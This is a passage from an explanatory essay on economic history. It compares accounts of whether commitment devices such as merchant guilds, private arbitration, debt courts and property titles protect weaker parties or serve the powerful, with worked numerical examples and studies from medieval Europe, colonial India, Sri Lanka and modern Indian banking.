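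The main evidence comes from German merchants in Bruges. In 1280 they and most other foreign traders moved to Aardenburg to protest abuses, and they returned two years later with a new agreement. Bruges then kept its promises to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but not to the Germans, whose local office had no power over merchants back home. The German towns acquired that power in 1284, during an embargo on Norway. They posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers, and when Bremen refused to join, they expelled its merchants from every German trading office abroad. In 1307 the Germans boycotted Bruges alone. This time the city kept the agreement, and trade in Flanders grew for decades.

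Greif also asks why powerful rulers would have helped foreign merchants to organise if guilds were only cartels. He answers that the rulers gained too, because merchants who felt safe brought more trade.

### Merchant guilds as cartels

Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, argue instead that rulers supported guilds because guilds were good at paying them. A ruler who wants to tax local trade doesn't know how much the merchants earn. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they earn 100 in good years and 50 in bad ones, equally often. A tax collector who knows the truth can report 50 every year and pocket the rest, and he is too poor to pay for this privilege in advance. A guild can pool its members' money and pay a fixed 70 a year for the exclusive right to trade. The ruler then collects 20 more a year than before, and the merchants keep 5 on average. Customers and excluded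 traders bear the cost of the monopoly.

This arrangement is also a commitment device. The ruler promises to keep competitors out, the guild promises to pay, and each has a reason to keep its word. Dessí and Ogilvie add that a guild, once established, had an incentive to entrench itself and bargain harder with its ruler. This gave the ruler a reason to also welcome foreign guilds, though local guilds often opposed this.

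They support their account with evidence that most guilds never needed protection abroad. The merchants' guild of Paris, then Europe's largest city, mainly supplied Paris. The guild in Bruges made its money by forcing foreigners to trade through its members. Guilds also caused much of the violence they supposedly protected merchants from. In Acre, Pisans and Genoese fought in the 1220s, and Venetians and Genoese in the 1250s. The Genoese also claimed that other nations should pay them to trade on the Black Sea. When a guild called a boycott, its rivals often took over the trade, as the Genoese and Venetians did in Sicily in 1137 after the Pisans stopped trading there. Merchants with a strong home government could rely on its navy instead, as when Genoa sent its fleet after a ruler confiscated Genoese goods in 1231.

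Both sides cite the boycott of Bruges that the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, began in 1358. Greif stresses that Cologne refused the privileges Bruges offered it to break ranks, and that Bruges came to terms in 1360. Dessí and Ogilvie stress the smuggling, and point out that the Flemish rulers later rewarded Kampen and Nuremberg, the chief embargo-breakers. The two accounts are compatible, since Dessí and Ogilvie accept that the boycott still damaged Flanders, and Bruges did settle.

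Greif's trade figures are less persuasive. Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1160, and it rose to 1,057 after a security agreement in 1161. The agreement barely lowered customs duties, so the increase suggests merchants cared a great deal about safety. But Greif adds in a footnote that the agreement held because Genoa and the North African ruler were political allies, which means the threat of a boycott explains little about why it held.

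The two sides also disagree about whether guilds were monopolies. Greif says they were not, because newcomers could pay to join. Dessí and Ogilvie find this inconsistent with his claim that members earned profits large enough to serve as a bond. They cite the Hanse in London, which by the thirteenth century admitted only members of certain towns' guilds. Those guilds made it very hard for craftsmen to join.

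Ogilvie, in *Institutions and European Trade* (2011), extends the criticism to the wider claim that merchant guilds fuelled the medieval growth of trade. A review quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Merchant Guilds* summarises her conclusion that guilds were one of many ways to solve merchants' problems, and probably the least efficient. Her work with Edwards on the Champagne fairs, where public authorities enforced contracts, supports the idea that trade could grow without relying on guilds. In a later book on guilds, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Medieval Guilds* (2019), she allows that they sometimes benefited the public, but concludes that they mainly enriched their members and paid off the political elites who protected them.

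Ogilvie's side better explains why guilds were so common, since most had no foreign ruler to restrain. Greif's side has a good case that some boycotts made some rulers behave. Greif also reports that after 1360 the Hansa's disputes were mostly about trade privileges and no longer about safety. The German towns built an organisation to stop Bruges from cheating them, then used it to win better terms. Merchants can use the same boycott to punish a ruler for robbing them or for letting in their competitors.

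### The Maghribi traders

Greif also studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean whose letters have survived. They sent goods overseas to agents who could easily have stolen them. In Greif's account, a merchant whose agent cheated him told the rest of the group, and none of them would hire that agent again. When a trader accused Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, of embezzlement in about 1055, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation, according to Greif.

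Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, re-examined the cases and concluded that none shows that such a coalition existed. They found that Maghribi traders used informal pressure but also went to court, much as European merchants did. Greif had already answered an earlier version of their argument in 2008, in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. He accused them of relying on anecdotes, analysed all the available primary sources quantitatively, and rejected the claim that courts had a major role in supporting the trade. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, again contrasted the Maghribis with the Genoese, who in his view relied more on the law and on each merchant's own dealings with an agent.

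Edwards and Ogilvie disagree with Greif less than the tone of the exchange suggests. They accept that reputation mattered, and Greif, in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, accepts that courts generally matter. They disagree about how much each contributed, and letters are poor evidence on this question. If the threat of expulsion works, agents seldom cheat, so there are few expulsions to write about. The same is true of lawsuits. A shortage of either in the letters is therefore hard to interpret.

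If Greif is right, a group of traders could hold its members to their agreements without any ruler's help, which supports the more hopeful view of commitment devices. But the threat of expulsion works only if membership is valuable, and it doesn't help an honest stranger whom the group won't admit. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the traders also needed courts, and much depends on who controlled those courts.

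### How a boycott can serve the strong

Boycotts can enforce bad rules as well as good ones. In *One Kind of Power*, Basu (1986) imagines a king who does nothing for his subjects and demands one unit of goods from each. Anyone who doesn't pay counts as disloyal, and so does anyone who trades with a disloyal person.

Suppose three traders each have four units of a different good, and each needs some of all three. If a trader refused to pay the king, he would keep his four units, but he expects that the other two would shun him and he would have to go without their goods, so he pays. The king doesn't need soldiers, because each trader is afraid of what the others will do. In Basu's model, they would go on paying even if the king's displeasure did them no harm. They would even throw away one unit a year if there were no king and it were only a custom. All three would be better off if they stopped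 together, but none of them wants to stop first.

Basu then applies the idea to a village with a landlord, a labourer and a merchant. His model is algebraic, so these numbers are only an illustration. The labourer can earn 50 elsewhere and gains another 10 from buying goods from the merchant, so he has 60 without the landlord. The landlord would normally have to pay him at least 50 for the same work.

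Now the landlord announces that he will stop buying from the merchant if the merchant serves a labourer who has refused to work for the landlord. The landlord is the bigger customer, so the merchant would rather lose the labourer. If the labourer refuses the landlord's offer, he is left with 50. If he accepts a wage of 42, he keeps his 10 from the merchant and ends up with 52. He accepts, and is 8 worse off than if he had never met the landlord. The landlord saves 8 on the wage, and the village produces nothing extra. The landlord could cut the wage as low as 40.

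Basu denies that the labourer's choice is voluntary in the ordinary sense. He compares it to a robbery in which a man gives up his watch to save his life. The man makes the best choice he has, but the robber has taken away the option of walking home with both. A shop customer, by contrast, can leave without buying anything and be no worse off. Basu is criticising Milton and Rose Friedman, who wrote that a voluntary exchange happens only if both sides believe they will benefit.

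### Would the landlord carry out his threat?

Suppose the labourer refuses and the merchant goes on serving him. To carry out his threat, the landlord would have to stop buying from the merchant, and if he gains 15 a year from those purchases, the punishment costs him more than the 8 he was trying to save. Once the labourer has refused, punishing anyone brings the landlord no direct benefit. Basu acknowledges this problem, quoting the economist Amartya Sen, but keeps the threat in his model because people do make such threats. He also suggests that a landlord may have a reputation for vindictiveness.

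Reputation can be enough if the landlord expects to hire labourers for many years. Saving 8 a year from next year on is worth 72 to him at the earlier discount factor, so he may give up a year's purchases to keep labourers afraid of him. *A new and robust subgame perfect equilibrium* (Hatlebakk 2002) shows that the landlord can get the same result with simple strategies in an endlessly repeated version of Basu's game, with the merchant receiving a share of the extra profit. *Triadic power relations in rural Nepal* (Hatlebakk 2011) finds that a single landlord facing several merchants can make the threat credible even in one round, presumably because he can take his business to another merchant. Survey data from Nepal supported the three-party model, and the landlords' influence through merchants depended on the number of landlords.

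A commitment device would make the threat credible more easily. If the merchant signs a contract to pay the landlord 20 whenever he serves a labourer who has refused the landlord's offer, and a court will enforce it, the landlord no longer needs a reputation for spite. Labourers who know about the contract accept the offer, so the merchant never has to turn anyone away and will sign for a small fee. An observer would see only labourers who had agreed to work for 42, with no boycott and no broken contracts. Exclusive contracts between firms can raise a similar problem.

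The labourer would be safer if the court refused to enforce this contract. He would also be safer if the merchant had already bound himself to serve every customer, because the landlord's threat would then be useless. One binding promise by the merchant leaves the labourer 8 worse off and another protects him, so the result depends on who can get the merchant's signature first and which promise the court will uphold.

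### Where the two views differ

The two views differ in what they expect to happen to the parties' positions after a new commitment device appears.

| Point of difference | If devices mainly protect the weaker party | If devices mainly serve those who write and enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | The weaker party can still refuse, and more people want to deal with it | Refusing becomes more costly, at the start or at renewal |
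| Control of enforcement | Either side can use the enforcer against the other | The stronger side chooses, pays or is the enforcer |
| Flexibility | The terms bind both sides, and changes need both to agree | The stronger side can reinterpret or change terms that still bind the weaker one |
| Outsiders | They gain from more trade | They pay higher prices or lose the right to compete |
| Reversibility | People drop the device once they no longer need it | Those who profit from it keep it going |

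The guild records contain evidence on several of these points, including flexibility. Dessí and Ogilvie report that rulers often granted privileges in vague terms, which led to disputes between merchants that the rulers could charge for settling. In 1360 the Hansa had its privileges in Bruges written out in detail to prevent one-sided interpretations. It could insist on this because it had just shown that it could stay away from the city. A single foreign merchant would have had to accept whatever wording Bruges offered.

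The clearest test between the two accounts of guilds is whether guilds ended once merchants no longer needed their protection. Greif links the decline of merchant guilds to the rise of states, which took over protecting merchants abroad. If protection had been the guilds' main purpose, they should have faded wherever states could provide it, but in some parts of Europe guilds lasted until well after 1800.

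## The view that strict enforcement weakens cooperation

Both sides in the dispute over guilds assume that stronger enforcement makes people keep more of their promises, and they argue about who benefits. Some scholars of contracts doubt that assumption. They think a great deal of trade rests on relational contracts, understandings that people keep without outside enforcement because they value the continuing relationship. People in such relationships often forgive some lapses, as when a supplier lets a good customer cancel an order or a lender waits until the next harvest to be repaid. On this view, stricter enforcement can take away the reason to forgive, and both parties may end up worse off.

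### Orders that buyers could cancel

*Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, by the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay (1963), reports on interviews about how much manufacturers used contract law. The interviews were with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies, nearly all with plants in Wisconsin, and six law firms. By law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller's expenses so far plus the seller's expected profit. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about this expected to be able to cancel and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept cancellations.

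Many of these firms had no agreed contract to enforce. Buyers and sellers sent each other printed forms with contradictory small print that hardly anyone read. One packaging manufacturer audited a sample of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that more than half each year lacked agreed terms or a binding contract. None of the purchasing agents and sales managers had been through a contract trial. Private contract disputes made up less than 5% of the civil suits filed in federal trial courts in 1961.

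The firms Macaulay studied kept their word for reasons other than the threat of a lawsuit. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years, sellers wanted repeat orders, and news of bad work got around. Many businessmen also thought that insisting on the contract did harm. A supplier held to the letter of a contract does only what it requires, and a lawsuit usually ends the relationship. One businessman told Macaulay that people could settle any dispute "if you keep the lawyers and accountants out of it." Critics of smart contracts similarly complain that a program can't overlook a breach.

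Macaulay warned that his sample might be badly biased. His interviews also show the limits of goodwill. Car manufacturers wrote agreements that gave their parts suppliers few legal rights, if any, so the manufacturer decided how much flexibility a supplier got. The most common business contract case in the appeal courts was a dealer suing a manufacturer for cancelling his franchise. Goodwill protected a dealer only while the manufacturer wanted his business. After that he could only sue, and he still owed rent on his showroom and had tools for servicing Plymouths that fitted no other make.

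### Private judges in diamonds and grain

In *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which ran its own courts. Its members, about 2,000 of them, could close a deal with a handshake and a two-word blessing in Yiddish and Hebrew. They had to bring their disputes with one another to the club, which could fine or expel anyone who went to a public court instead. Members brought about 150 disputes a year and settled an estimated 85% of them in a compulsory conciliation meeting. The club kept a judgment secret if the loser paid within ten working days. Otherwise, it posted his picture on the wall and told the other diamond exchanges around the world.

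Bernstein explained that public courts served dealers badly. A New York lawsuit could take three years, and judges seldom awarded lost profits because they thought them too speculative. A dealer waiting for his money might have to default on his own debts.

The club was strict, however. It did not let bankrupt members write off any of their debts, and it once ordered a dealer who had wrongly accused another of theft to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity. The diamond trade is therefore good evidence that merchants can manage without public courts, but not that they do better with mild enforcement. Even the evidence that they can manage without courts may no longer hold, since Richman reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among the dealers has eroded and that they have lost confidence in their arbitration.

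Grain traders show more clearly how forgiveness and strictness fit together. Bernstein's *Merchant law in a merchant court* examines the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body that has arbitrated its members' disputes since 1896. Its arbitrators know the trade well, but they apply the written contract and the trade rules rather than custom, even where the parties had been behaving differently. Public courts often do the reverse, because the Uniform Commercial Code, the main American law on sales, lets judges use past behaviour to interpret a contract.

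Suppose a buyer twice accepts late grain as a kindness to a supplier. If a third late delivery leads to a dispute, the supplier can argue in a public court that the delivery date never mattered. A careful buyer will therefore complain the first time. If the buyer knows that an arbitrator will enforce the written date regardless, the buyer can be lenient without weakening a later claim. Bernstein distinguishes the norms people follow to preserve a relationship from those they want a judge to apply once it is over. She also reports that in the cotton trade, a party gives up less by forgiving a breach under the industry's private system than under public law.

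On this evidence, strict enforcement at the end of a relationship can support leniency during it. Judges discourage leniency when they turn favours into obligations. According to Gillette (2004), the Code's defenders reply that Bernstein has at most found some conditions in which their approach works worse.

### When better courts break a promise

Enforcement can also weaken cooperation by making a broken relationship less costly. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, showed how. A firm promises its staff a bonus for good work of a kind that no court could measure, such as helping colleagues. If it refuses to pay, nobody can sue. But the staff will stop believing its promises, and the firm will have to fall back on pay tied to something a court can check, such as the number of units sold. It keeps its promise if:

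*gain from breaking the promise ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × (yearly value of the relationship − yearly value of the fallback)*

Here δ is the weight on next year's profit, as in the law merchant model. The figures below are invented. They assume a bonus of 30 and a δ of 0.7, so a loss of 1 in every future year is equivalent to a loss of about 2.33 today.

| Situation | Relationship, per year | Fallback, per year | Future loss from breaking the promise | Does the firm pay the bonus? |
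|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor courts | 20 | 5 | 35 | Yes |
| Better courts | 20 | 10 | 23 | No |
| Better courts that also improve the relationship | 26 | 10 | 37 | Yes |

With poor courts, the firm would save 30 by withholding the bonus and lose 35 as a result, so it pays the bonus. Better courts make the fallback worth 10, because the firm can now write a more useful enforceable contract. Withholding the bonus would still save 30 but would now lose the firm only 23. Its staff know this and don't rely on the bonus, so the firm earns 10 a year where it used to earn 20. Any fallback worth more than about 7 has this effect, so a moderate improvement in enforcement leaves the firm worse off than it was under the poor courts, until the fallback is worth 20.

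Baker and colleagues also proved that formal and informal promises can strengthen each other. They explained in an earlier version of the paper that better measurement can make the continuing relationship more valuable, which gives the firm more to lose by cheating. In the table's last row, the relationship is worth 26 and the firm pays again. The theory shows that better enforcement can do harm, but we need evidence to know how often it does.

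### Moneylenders and farmers in colonial India

The most detailed historical case comes from the Bombay Deccan, a dry region of western India that the British took over in 1818. Kranton and Swamy (1999), in *The hazards of piecemeal reform*, compared its credit market before and after the British set up civil courts.

Before the courts were set up, lenders collected debts themselves. Custom allowed a lender to keep a debtor from leaving his house or eating, or to make him sit in the sun until he came to terms. Only a lender who lived nearby could do this, so each village had few lenders, and they could charge high interest. But they had a reason to keep their borrowers in business. In a local proverb, the peasant was the moneylender's cow, too valuable to be allowed to die.

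These invented numbers fit Kranton and Swamy's model. A farmer harvests 50 in a good year and 20, just enough to live on, in a bad one, which comes one year in five. Each year he needs a loan that costs the lender 10, including interest, and a lender with no rivals charges him 20. In a bad year the lender could force him to pay, but the farmer would have to sell his land, and the lender would earn only 1 a year from the next, less capable owner. If the lender forgives the debt, he will earn 6 a year on average from the same farmer. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the extra 5 a year is worth 45 to the lender, so he forgives the 20.

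Once courts collect debts, anyone can lend to the farmer, and competition brings the charge down to 10. The lender no longer profits from the farmer, so the lender has no reason to spare him in a bad year. The farmer pays 10 a year instead of an average of 16, and looks better off when he takes out the loan. But in the first bad year he owes 10 that he needs for food, and he loses his land. In Baker and colleagues' example the courts made the fallback better, whereas here they make the relationship less profitable for the lender. In both cases the relationship becomes less valuable compared with the fallback, which weakens the reason to be generous.

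The records support the first half of this account well. Lenders soon sued in large numbers after the British issued a legal code in 1827. In 1872 the courts in Ahmednagar district decided 71% of civil cases after hearing only one side. The Marwaris were an immigrant community who specialised in lending. In 18 villages of Poona district, the average number of Marwari lenders who owned land rose from about ten in 1855 to fifteen in 1875. Of 454 indebted farmers in Ahmednagar, 41% owed money to more than one lender.

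The second half of the argument, that lenders stopped forgiving, depends on testimony. Peasants complained in an 1840 petition that lenders used to moderate their demands in bad times and now took everything. A later government commission concluded that a lender without rivals preferred to leave a borrower on his land, but seized it when other lenders moved in. Kranton and Swamy have no figures on interest rates before and after the courts were introduced, or on whether farmers became poorer. Some witnesses also remembered the past too fondly. In 1852 a British official, Captain Wingate, described the old relationship between lender and debtor as one of mutual confidence, which is hard to reconcile with lenders making debtors sit in the sun.

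### The riots of 1875

In 1875 farmers in parts of Poona and Ahmednagar attacked moneylenders and took their bonds, the signed papers that lenders used in court to win their cases. The riots began after lenders refused to advance money for the land tax. Farmers were already deep in debt because they had borrowed to grow cotton while the American Civil War kept American cotton off the market. Cotton prices fell when the war ended, and other crop prices fell after 1870.

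Kranton and Swamy's model predicts the lenders' refusal to help in a bad year, and the farmers' destruction of bonds suggests that they feared the courts. But any debtor gains from destroying a bond, whatever he thinks of the law, and Kranton and Swamy accept that falling prices would have hurt farmers with or without courts. The courts probably made the crisis worse for some farmers, but the evidence can't show that they caused the riots.

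Much of this evidence comes from the commission that the government appointed to explain the riots, which may have been biased. According to UCLA's history of the unrest, the historian Neil Charlesworth doubted that the riots were exceptional. One of the commission's four members came from the United Provinces, whose government was in a dispute with Bombay's about how to tax and administer land, so he could be expected to find fault with Bombay's system.

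The climate may also explain some of the harshness. Nath (2021), in *Credit risk in colonial India*, found that moneylenders in early twentieth-century South India set inflexible terms in dry areas, where harvests often failed, and more flexible ones in irrigated areas. The Deccan was also dry, but it had been just as dry before the courts arrived, so climate does not explain a change over time.

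The riots led to the Deccan Agriculturists' Relief Act of 1879, the first major attempt to regulate credit markets in colonial India, according to Chaudhary and Swamy (2017). Protecting borrowers by law proved difficult. A 1902 official review, quoted in *A Hundred Years Ago*, called the resulting litigation "a contest of dishonesty" that favoured the side willing to go further in perjury.

### Who gets forgiven

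People who favour formal enforcement reply that informal forgiveness helps only insiders. A lender forgives a farmer he knows and expects to profit from, but does not lend to a stranger at all. The Deccan evidence supports them too. Before the courts were introduced, lenders from outside a village could not collect debts there, so they did not lend. From the 1840s farmers cultivated more land, largely with money from immigrant lenders, and Kranton and Swamy think credit would probably have been scarcer and more expensive without the courts. In modern India, Visaria (2012) found that stricter enforcement through new debt tribunals cut interest rates on new loans by 1.4 to 2 percentage points.

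The old system was also harsher to people of low standing. A lender could restrain an inferior or an equal, but he would plead with a superior, appeal to his honour, and perhaps lie down on his doorstep. Farmers also paid for the forgiveness they got. In Kranton and Swamy's model, a lender without rivals charges so much that the farmer is no better off than if he had sold his land and worked for wages.

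The diamond club had similar barriers. An applicant needed two years in the trade, and the club displayed his picture for ten days so that members could object. There was usually a waiting list. Members' children and their spouses faced easier rules, and a member's widow got in automatically without paying the $5,000 fee. A newcomer also needed more capital than an established dealer, because sellers gave little credit to people without a reputation. Bernstein concluded that a newcomer who tried to make up for this by offering a court-enforceable contract would have to pay a much higher price, since dealers put little value on such contracts.

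Private enforcement need not be this closed. The grain association publishes its rules and decisions, so a stranger can read the rules before he trades, which he can't do with a reputation. It also charges non-members the same filing fees as members. *The NGFA Arbitration System at Work* (Bernstein, 2007), a favourable report that the association hosts on its website, found no sign of bias against non-members. Large firms still had more say in drafting the rules. The 20 largest members held nine of the 21 seats on the drafting subcommittees and the 600 smallest held five, although every firm had one vote on the final text.

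### What evidence would settle it

The Deccan records lack the most important facts: what borrowers paid, how often lenders forgave them in bad years, and who lost their land. A better study would follow the same villages through droughts before and after courts opened, and compare them with villages where courts opened later. If enforcement stops lenders from forgiving debts, established borrowers should lose more land in a drought after the courts open. If the reply is right, people who could not borrow before should gain, and the study would need to measure whether they gain more than established borrowers lose.

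*A Policy of Credit Disruption* (Chaudhary and Swamy, 2018) examines a change in the opposite direction, a 1900 law that made it harder to use land as security for a loan in Punjab. Using district data from 1890 to 1910, Chaudhary and Swamy found that mortgage lending fell but that the area under crops and the number of cattle did not suffer, at least in the short run. Farmers in Punjab apparently needed secured credit less than its advocates would expect. District totals, however, don't show whether individual families kept their farms in bad years.

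A test would also have to vary what the courts enforce. British courts in the Deccan upheld only simple debts, where the farmer owed the same sum whatever the weather. They would not enforce a deal in which the lender forgave the loan in a drought and the farmer promised to keep borrowing from him. If farmers lost less land where courts upheld such deals, the harm came from the narrow range of contracts the courts enforced, not from enforcement itself. But a farmer who had signed such a deal would again have had a single lender, who could charge him more because he couldn't borrow elsewhere.

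## Whether the weaker party has alternatives: credit and labour contracts

A farmer with only one possible lender pays almost whatever that lender asks. Supporters and critics of commitment devices agree on this but disagree about how a new device affects his alternatives. Supporters expect more lenders to compete for him because he can now bind himself to repay. Critics expect him to lose more by refusing a contract, either at the first signing or at renewal. Economists have examined the question for small businesses in Sri Lanka, bank borrowers in India and industrial workers in Victorian Britain.

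### A title deed and one lender

The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto argued that poor people own houses and land that could get them loans if they had legal titles to pledge. Without a title, a lender can't seize the house, so the owner can't bind herself to repay. Governments around the world took up his remedy of registering property. (A lender that can lock a borrower's phone from a distance creates collateral in a similar way.)

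*Incentives and the de Soto Effect* (Besley, Burchardi and Ghatak, 2011) models who gains from better collateral. A borrower puts a loan into a project that either succeeds or fails. The harder she works, the more likely it is to succeed, but the lender can't observe her effort. If the project succeeds, she pays an agreed sum. If it fails, she has no income, and the lender takes whatever collateral the law lets it seize. The larger the gap between these two payments, the less she gains from working harder. If she owed the same amount either way, she would keep the whole reward for her extra effort.

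The figures below are invented, and they simplify the model by fixing the size of the loan. A successful project yields 100 and a failed one yields nothing. The loan costs the lender 20, including interest on its own funds. To give the project a probability *p* of success, the borrower must put in effort worth 50*p*², so a 50% chance takes effort worth 12.5. A better title raises the collateral from nothing to 10. The higher-cost rival lender in the table would need to recover 28 on the same loan.

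| Who could lend to her | Collateral | Payment if the project succeeds | Chance of success | Borrower's gain | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lender | 0 | 50 | 50% | 12.5 | 5 |
| One lender | 10 | 60 | 50% | 2.5 | 15 |
| One lender and a costlier rival | 0 | 50 | 50% | 12.5 | 5 |
| One lender and a costlier rival | 10 | 33.5 | 76% | 19.2 | 8 |
| Two equal lenders | 0 | 27.6 | 72% | 26.2 | 0 |
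| Two equal lenders | 10 | 21.3 | 89% | 29.4 | 0 |

When a borrower has no collateral and only one possible lender, the lender asks for 50 if her project succeeds. If it asked for 60, she would work less, the project would succeed only 40% of the time, and the lender would earn 4 instead of 5. She therefore gains 12.5 from the loan even though she cannot borrow elsewhere. Once the lender can seize 10 of collateral, it takes 60 if the project succeeds and 10 if it fails. The difference is still 50, so she works just as hard, and the lender gains 10 at her expense. She still accepts the loan because she gains 2.5, but she was better off when she had nothing to pledge.

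Suppose she could earn 10 some other way. Before she had the title, this would have made no difference, because the loan was worth 12.5 to her. Once she has the title, the lender has to leave her with at least 10, so she loses at most 2.5.

When two equal lenders compete for the borrower, they can't keep the extra 10. Collateral makes the loan less risky, and each lender cuts its charge to win her business. She then works harder because she keeps more of the return if she succeeds.

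The rows with a costlier rival give the strongest support for de Soto's argument. Without collateral, no lender can collect more than 25 on average from this borrower, so a rival that needs 28 stays out. Once her title lets the rival seize 10, lending to her becomes worthwhile, and she has an alternative she lacked before. The first lender then has to match the rival's best offer, which raises her gain from 12.5 to 19.2.

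Besley and colleagues conclude that registering property and increasing competition among lenders work best together. Where lenders don't compete, they write, leaving property rights undeveloped may even be best.

### What the model predicts for Sri Lanka

To estimate the size of these effects, Besley and colleagues fitted their model to survey data on 408 very small businesses in southern Sri Lanka. Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff had collected the data between 2005 and 2007, and had given randomly chosen owners grants of cash or stock. The grants make it possible to measure the effect of extra capital, and 1% more capital raised profits by about 0.57%. Besley and colleagues measured effort by hours worked, set the risk of failure to match the 5% of small loans at risk in Sri Lanka, and assumed that lenders paid 8% for their funds. They then varied the share of a borrower's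 wealth that a lender could seize, from nothing to all of it, for owners at the 5th, 25th and 50th percentiles of wealth.

If there is only one lender, the model predicts that the two richer groups' interest rates would fall from above 180% a year to about 90% as titles improved. The poorest group's rate would first rise from around 180% to nearly 200%, and would fall only once titles were fairly good. Rates this high are plausible, since owners who did not borrow from formal lenders reported that moneylenders charged 182% on average.

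Competition between lenders mattered more than titles. Interest rates were about 50 percentage points lower with two equal lenders and very poor titles than with a single lender and perfect titles. Under competition, moving from the worst titles to the best raised the borrower's welfare by about 2% of the value of a year's labour. Business profits rose by more, but mostly because owners worked longer hours, and Besley and colleagues subtract the cost of that effort when they calculate welfare. With a single lender, the same reform lowered the borrower's welfare by about 5% of that value, while the lender gained 5% to 10%.

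Nobody in the survey received a better title, so these are predictions, and some depend on assumptions that are hard to check. If projects are assumed to last two years instead of one, a single lender makes the poorest group worse off at every stage of the reform, while fewer borrowers lose if projects last six months. The model's distinctive prediction is that below a certain level of wealth, a moneylender offers everyone the same size of loan. Answers from the 42 poorest owners were consistent with this, but varied so much that they would have been consistent with almost any prediction. Answers from 361 better-off owners gave more convincing support to the prediction that their loans grow slowly with wealth.

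Besley and colleagues repeated the exercise for Ghana, where small business owners were much poorer. If there were only one lender, better titles would make an owner at the 33rd percentile of business capital worse off, whatever the titles' initial quality.

De Soto's supporters can reply that many poor people get no loan at all. Besley and colleagues tested this by adding a fixed cost to each project. Lenders then refuse the poorest borrowers because their loans would be too small to cover the cost. Better titles let some of these people borrow for the first time. That benefit can be large, though it is again larger where lenders compete. The reform is therefore most dangerous for people who can already borrow, but only from one lender.

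### Faster debt courts in India

Indian banks struggled to collect bad debts in court. In the mid-1980s, nearly 40% of the debt recovery cases pending in civil courts were more than eight years old. A 1993 law let the government set up Debt Recovery Tribunals, where banks and other financial institutions could sue for claims above 1 million rupees (roughly $20,000 at the exchange rate a decade later). Borrowers had thirty days to answer a summons. The tribunal could stop them from disposing of assets before the verdict, and they had to deposit 75% of the award before they could appeal. Until Parliament amended the law in 2000, they could not bring counter-claims against the bank.

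The rollout of the tribunals was close to an experiment, because how early a state got one depended partly on a lawsuit that had little to do with how its firms were borrowing. Five tribunals opened in 1994. The Delhi Bar Association then challenged the law, the Delhi High Court ruled against the law, and no more tribunals opened until the Supreme Court let the government resume in 1996. By 1999 most states had access to one.

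An early version of *Legal Reform and Loan Repayment* by Visaria (2005) compared loans above and below the 1 million rupee limit, before and after a tribunal opened, using the records of a large private bank. The tribunals reduced late payment by 3% to 10% on 798 loans that the bank had approved before the law. The 3% comes from comparing instalments on the same loan. Borrowers who had never been sued paid sooner, which is how a commitment device should work.

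The findings on interest rates were less stable. The 2005 version reported that new loans became 1 to 2 percentage points cheaper, and a later draft by Visaria found a similar drop. But in the 2005 version, the drop was not significant when Visaria compared loans to the same borrower, so the cheaper loans probably went to different firms. The bank's records also left out applicants it refused. The abstract of the published article, *Legal Reform and Loan Repayment* (Visaria, 2009), mentions lower rates only for larger loans.

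Three years later, in *The Distributive Impact of Reforms in Credit Enforcement*, von Lilienfeld-Toal, Mookherjee and Visaria (2012) reported that interest rates had risen. Among 1,683 Indian companies followed from 1992 to 2003, the average interest rate on a company's debts rose by about 1 percentage point after a tribunal opened. They also went back to the private bank's records and found that the rate on new loans had risen by 1.8 to 3.4 points, depending on the statistical controls. This analysis covered only loans of eight years or longer made since 1992, because the bank had deleted its records of loans repaid before 2000. They describe the 2009 article as finding that rates rose on average, but rose less on larger loans. If so, the larger loans became cheaper only relative to smaller ones.

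### How safer loans can become dearer

If firms repay more reliably, competing banks should charge less. Von Lilienfeld-Toal and colleagues attribute the rise in interest rates to limits on how much banks can lend. A bank needs loan officers who know the local firms, and training them takes time.

In their model, a firm repays only if defaulting would cost it at least as much. Defaulting costs it the part of its assets that a court would seize, plus a fixed loss such as damage to its reputation. The most a bank will lend is therefore:

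*largest loan = (share the court can seize × assets + fixed loss from default) ÷ (1 + interest rate)*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a small firm has assets of 10, a large one has assets of 120, and the fixed loss is 20 for both. A tribunal raises the share that a bank can expect to seize from 20% to 22%.

| Situation | Interest rate | Loan to small firm | Loan to large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
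| Before the tribunal | 10% | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Tribunal, banks can lend any amount at 10% | 10% | 20.2 | 42.2 |
| Tribunal, banks can lend only 60 in total | 14.3% | 19.4 | 40.6 |

The tribunal strengthens the large firm's promise to repay far more than the small firm's, because the large firm has more assets to seize. If banks can expand lending freely, both firms borrow more and nobody loses. If they can't, both firms compete for the same 60, and the interest rate rises until their combined demand falls to that amount. The small firm then pays the higher rate but gains almost nothing from the tribunal to offset it. This account fits the rise in interest rates, and it also fits Visaria's finding on late payment, because both firms now have more to lose by defaulting.

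Credit doesn't necessarily shift towards stronger borrowers. Von Lilienfeld-Toal and colleagues show that if lending capacity is only slightly limited, the largest firms may borrow less, because they could already borrow all they wanted and now face a higher rate. Smaller firms that banks had turned away or given less than they wanted would then gain. The outcome depends on how scarce credit is and on the mix of firms.

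In India the largest companies gained most. The researchers sorted the companies into four equal groups by their assets in 1990, before anyone knew about the tribunals. The table gives the results in millions of rupees at 2002 prices.

| Companies by size in 1990 | Average new long-term borrowing per year | Change in that borrowing after a tribunal opened | Change in plant and machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
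| Smallest quarter | 23 | −15 | −22 |
| Second quarter | 37 | +14 | −12 |
| Third quarter | 68 | −17 | −12 |
| Largest quarter | 480 | +185 | +415 |

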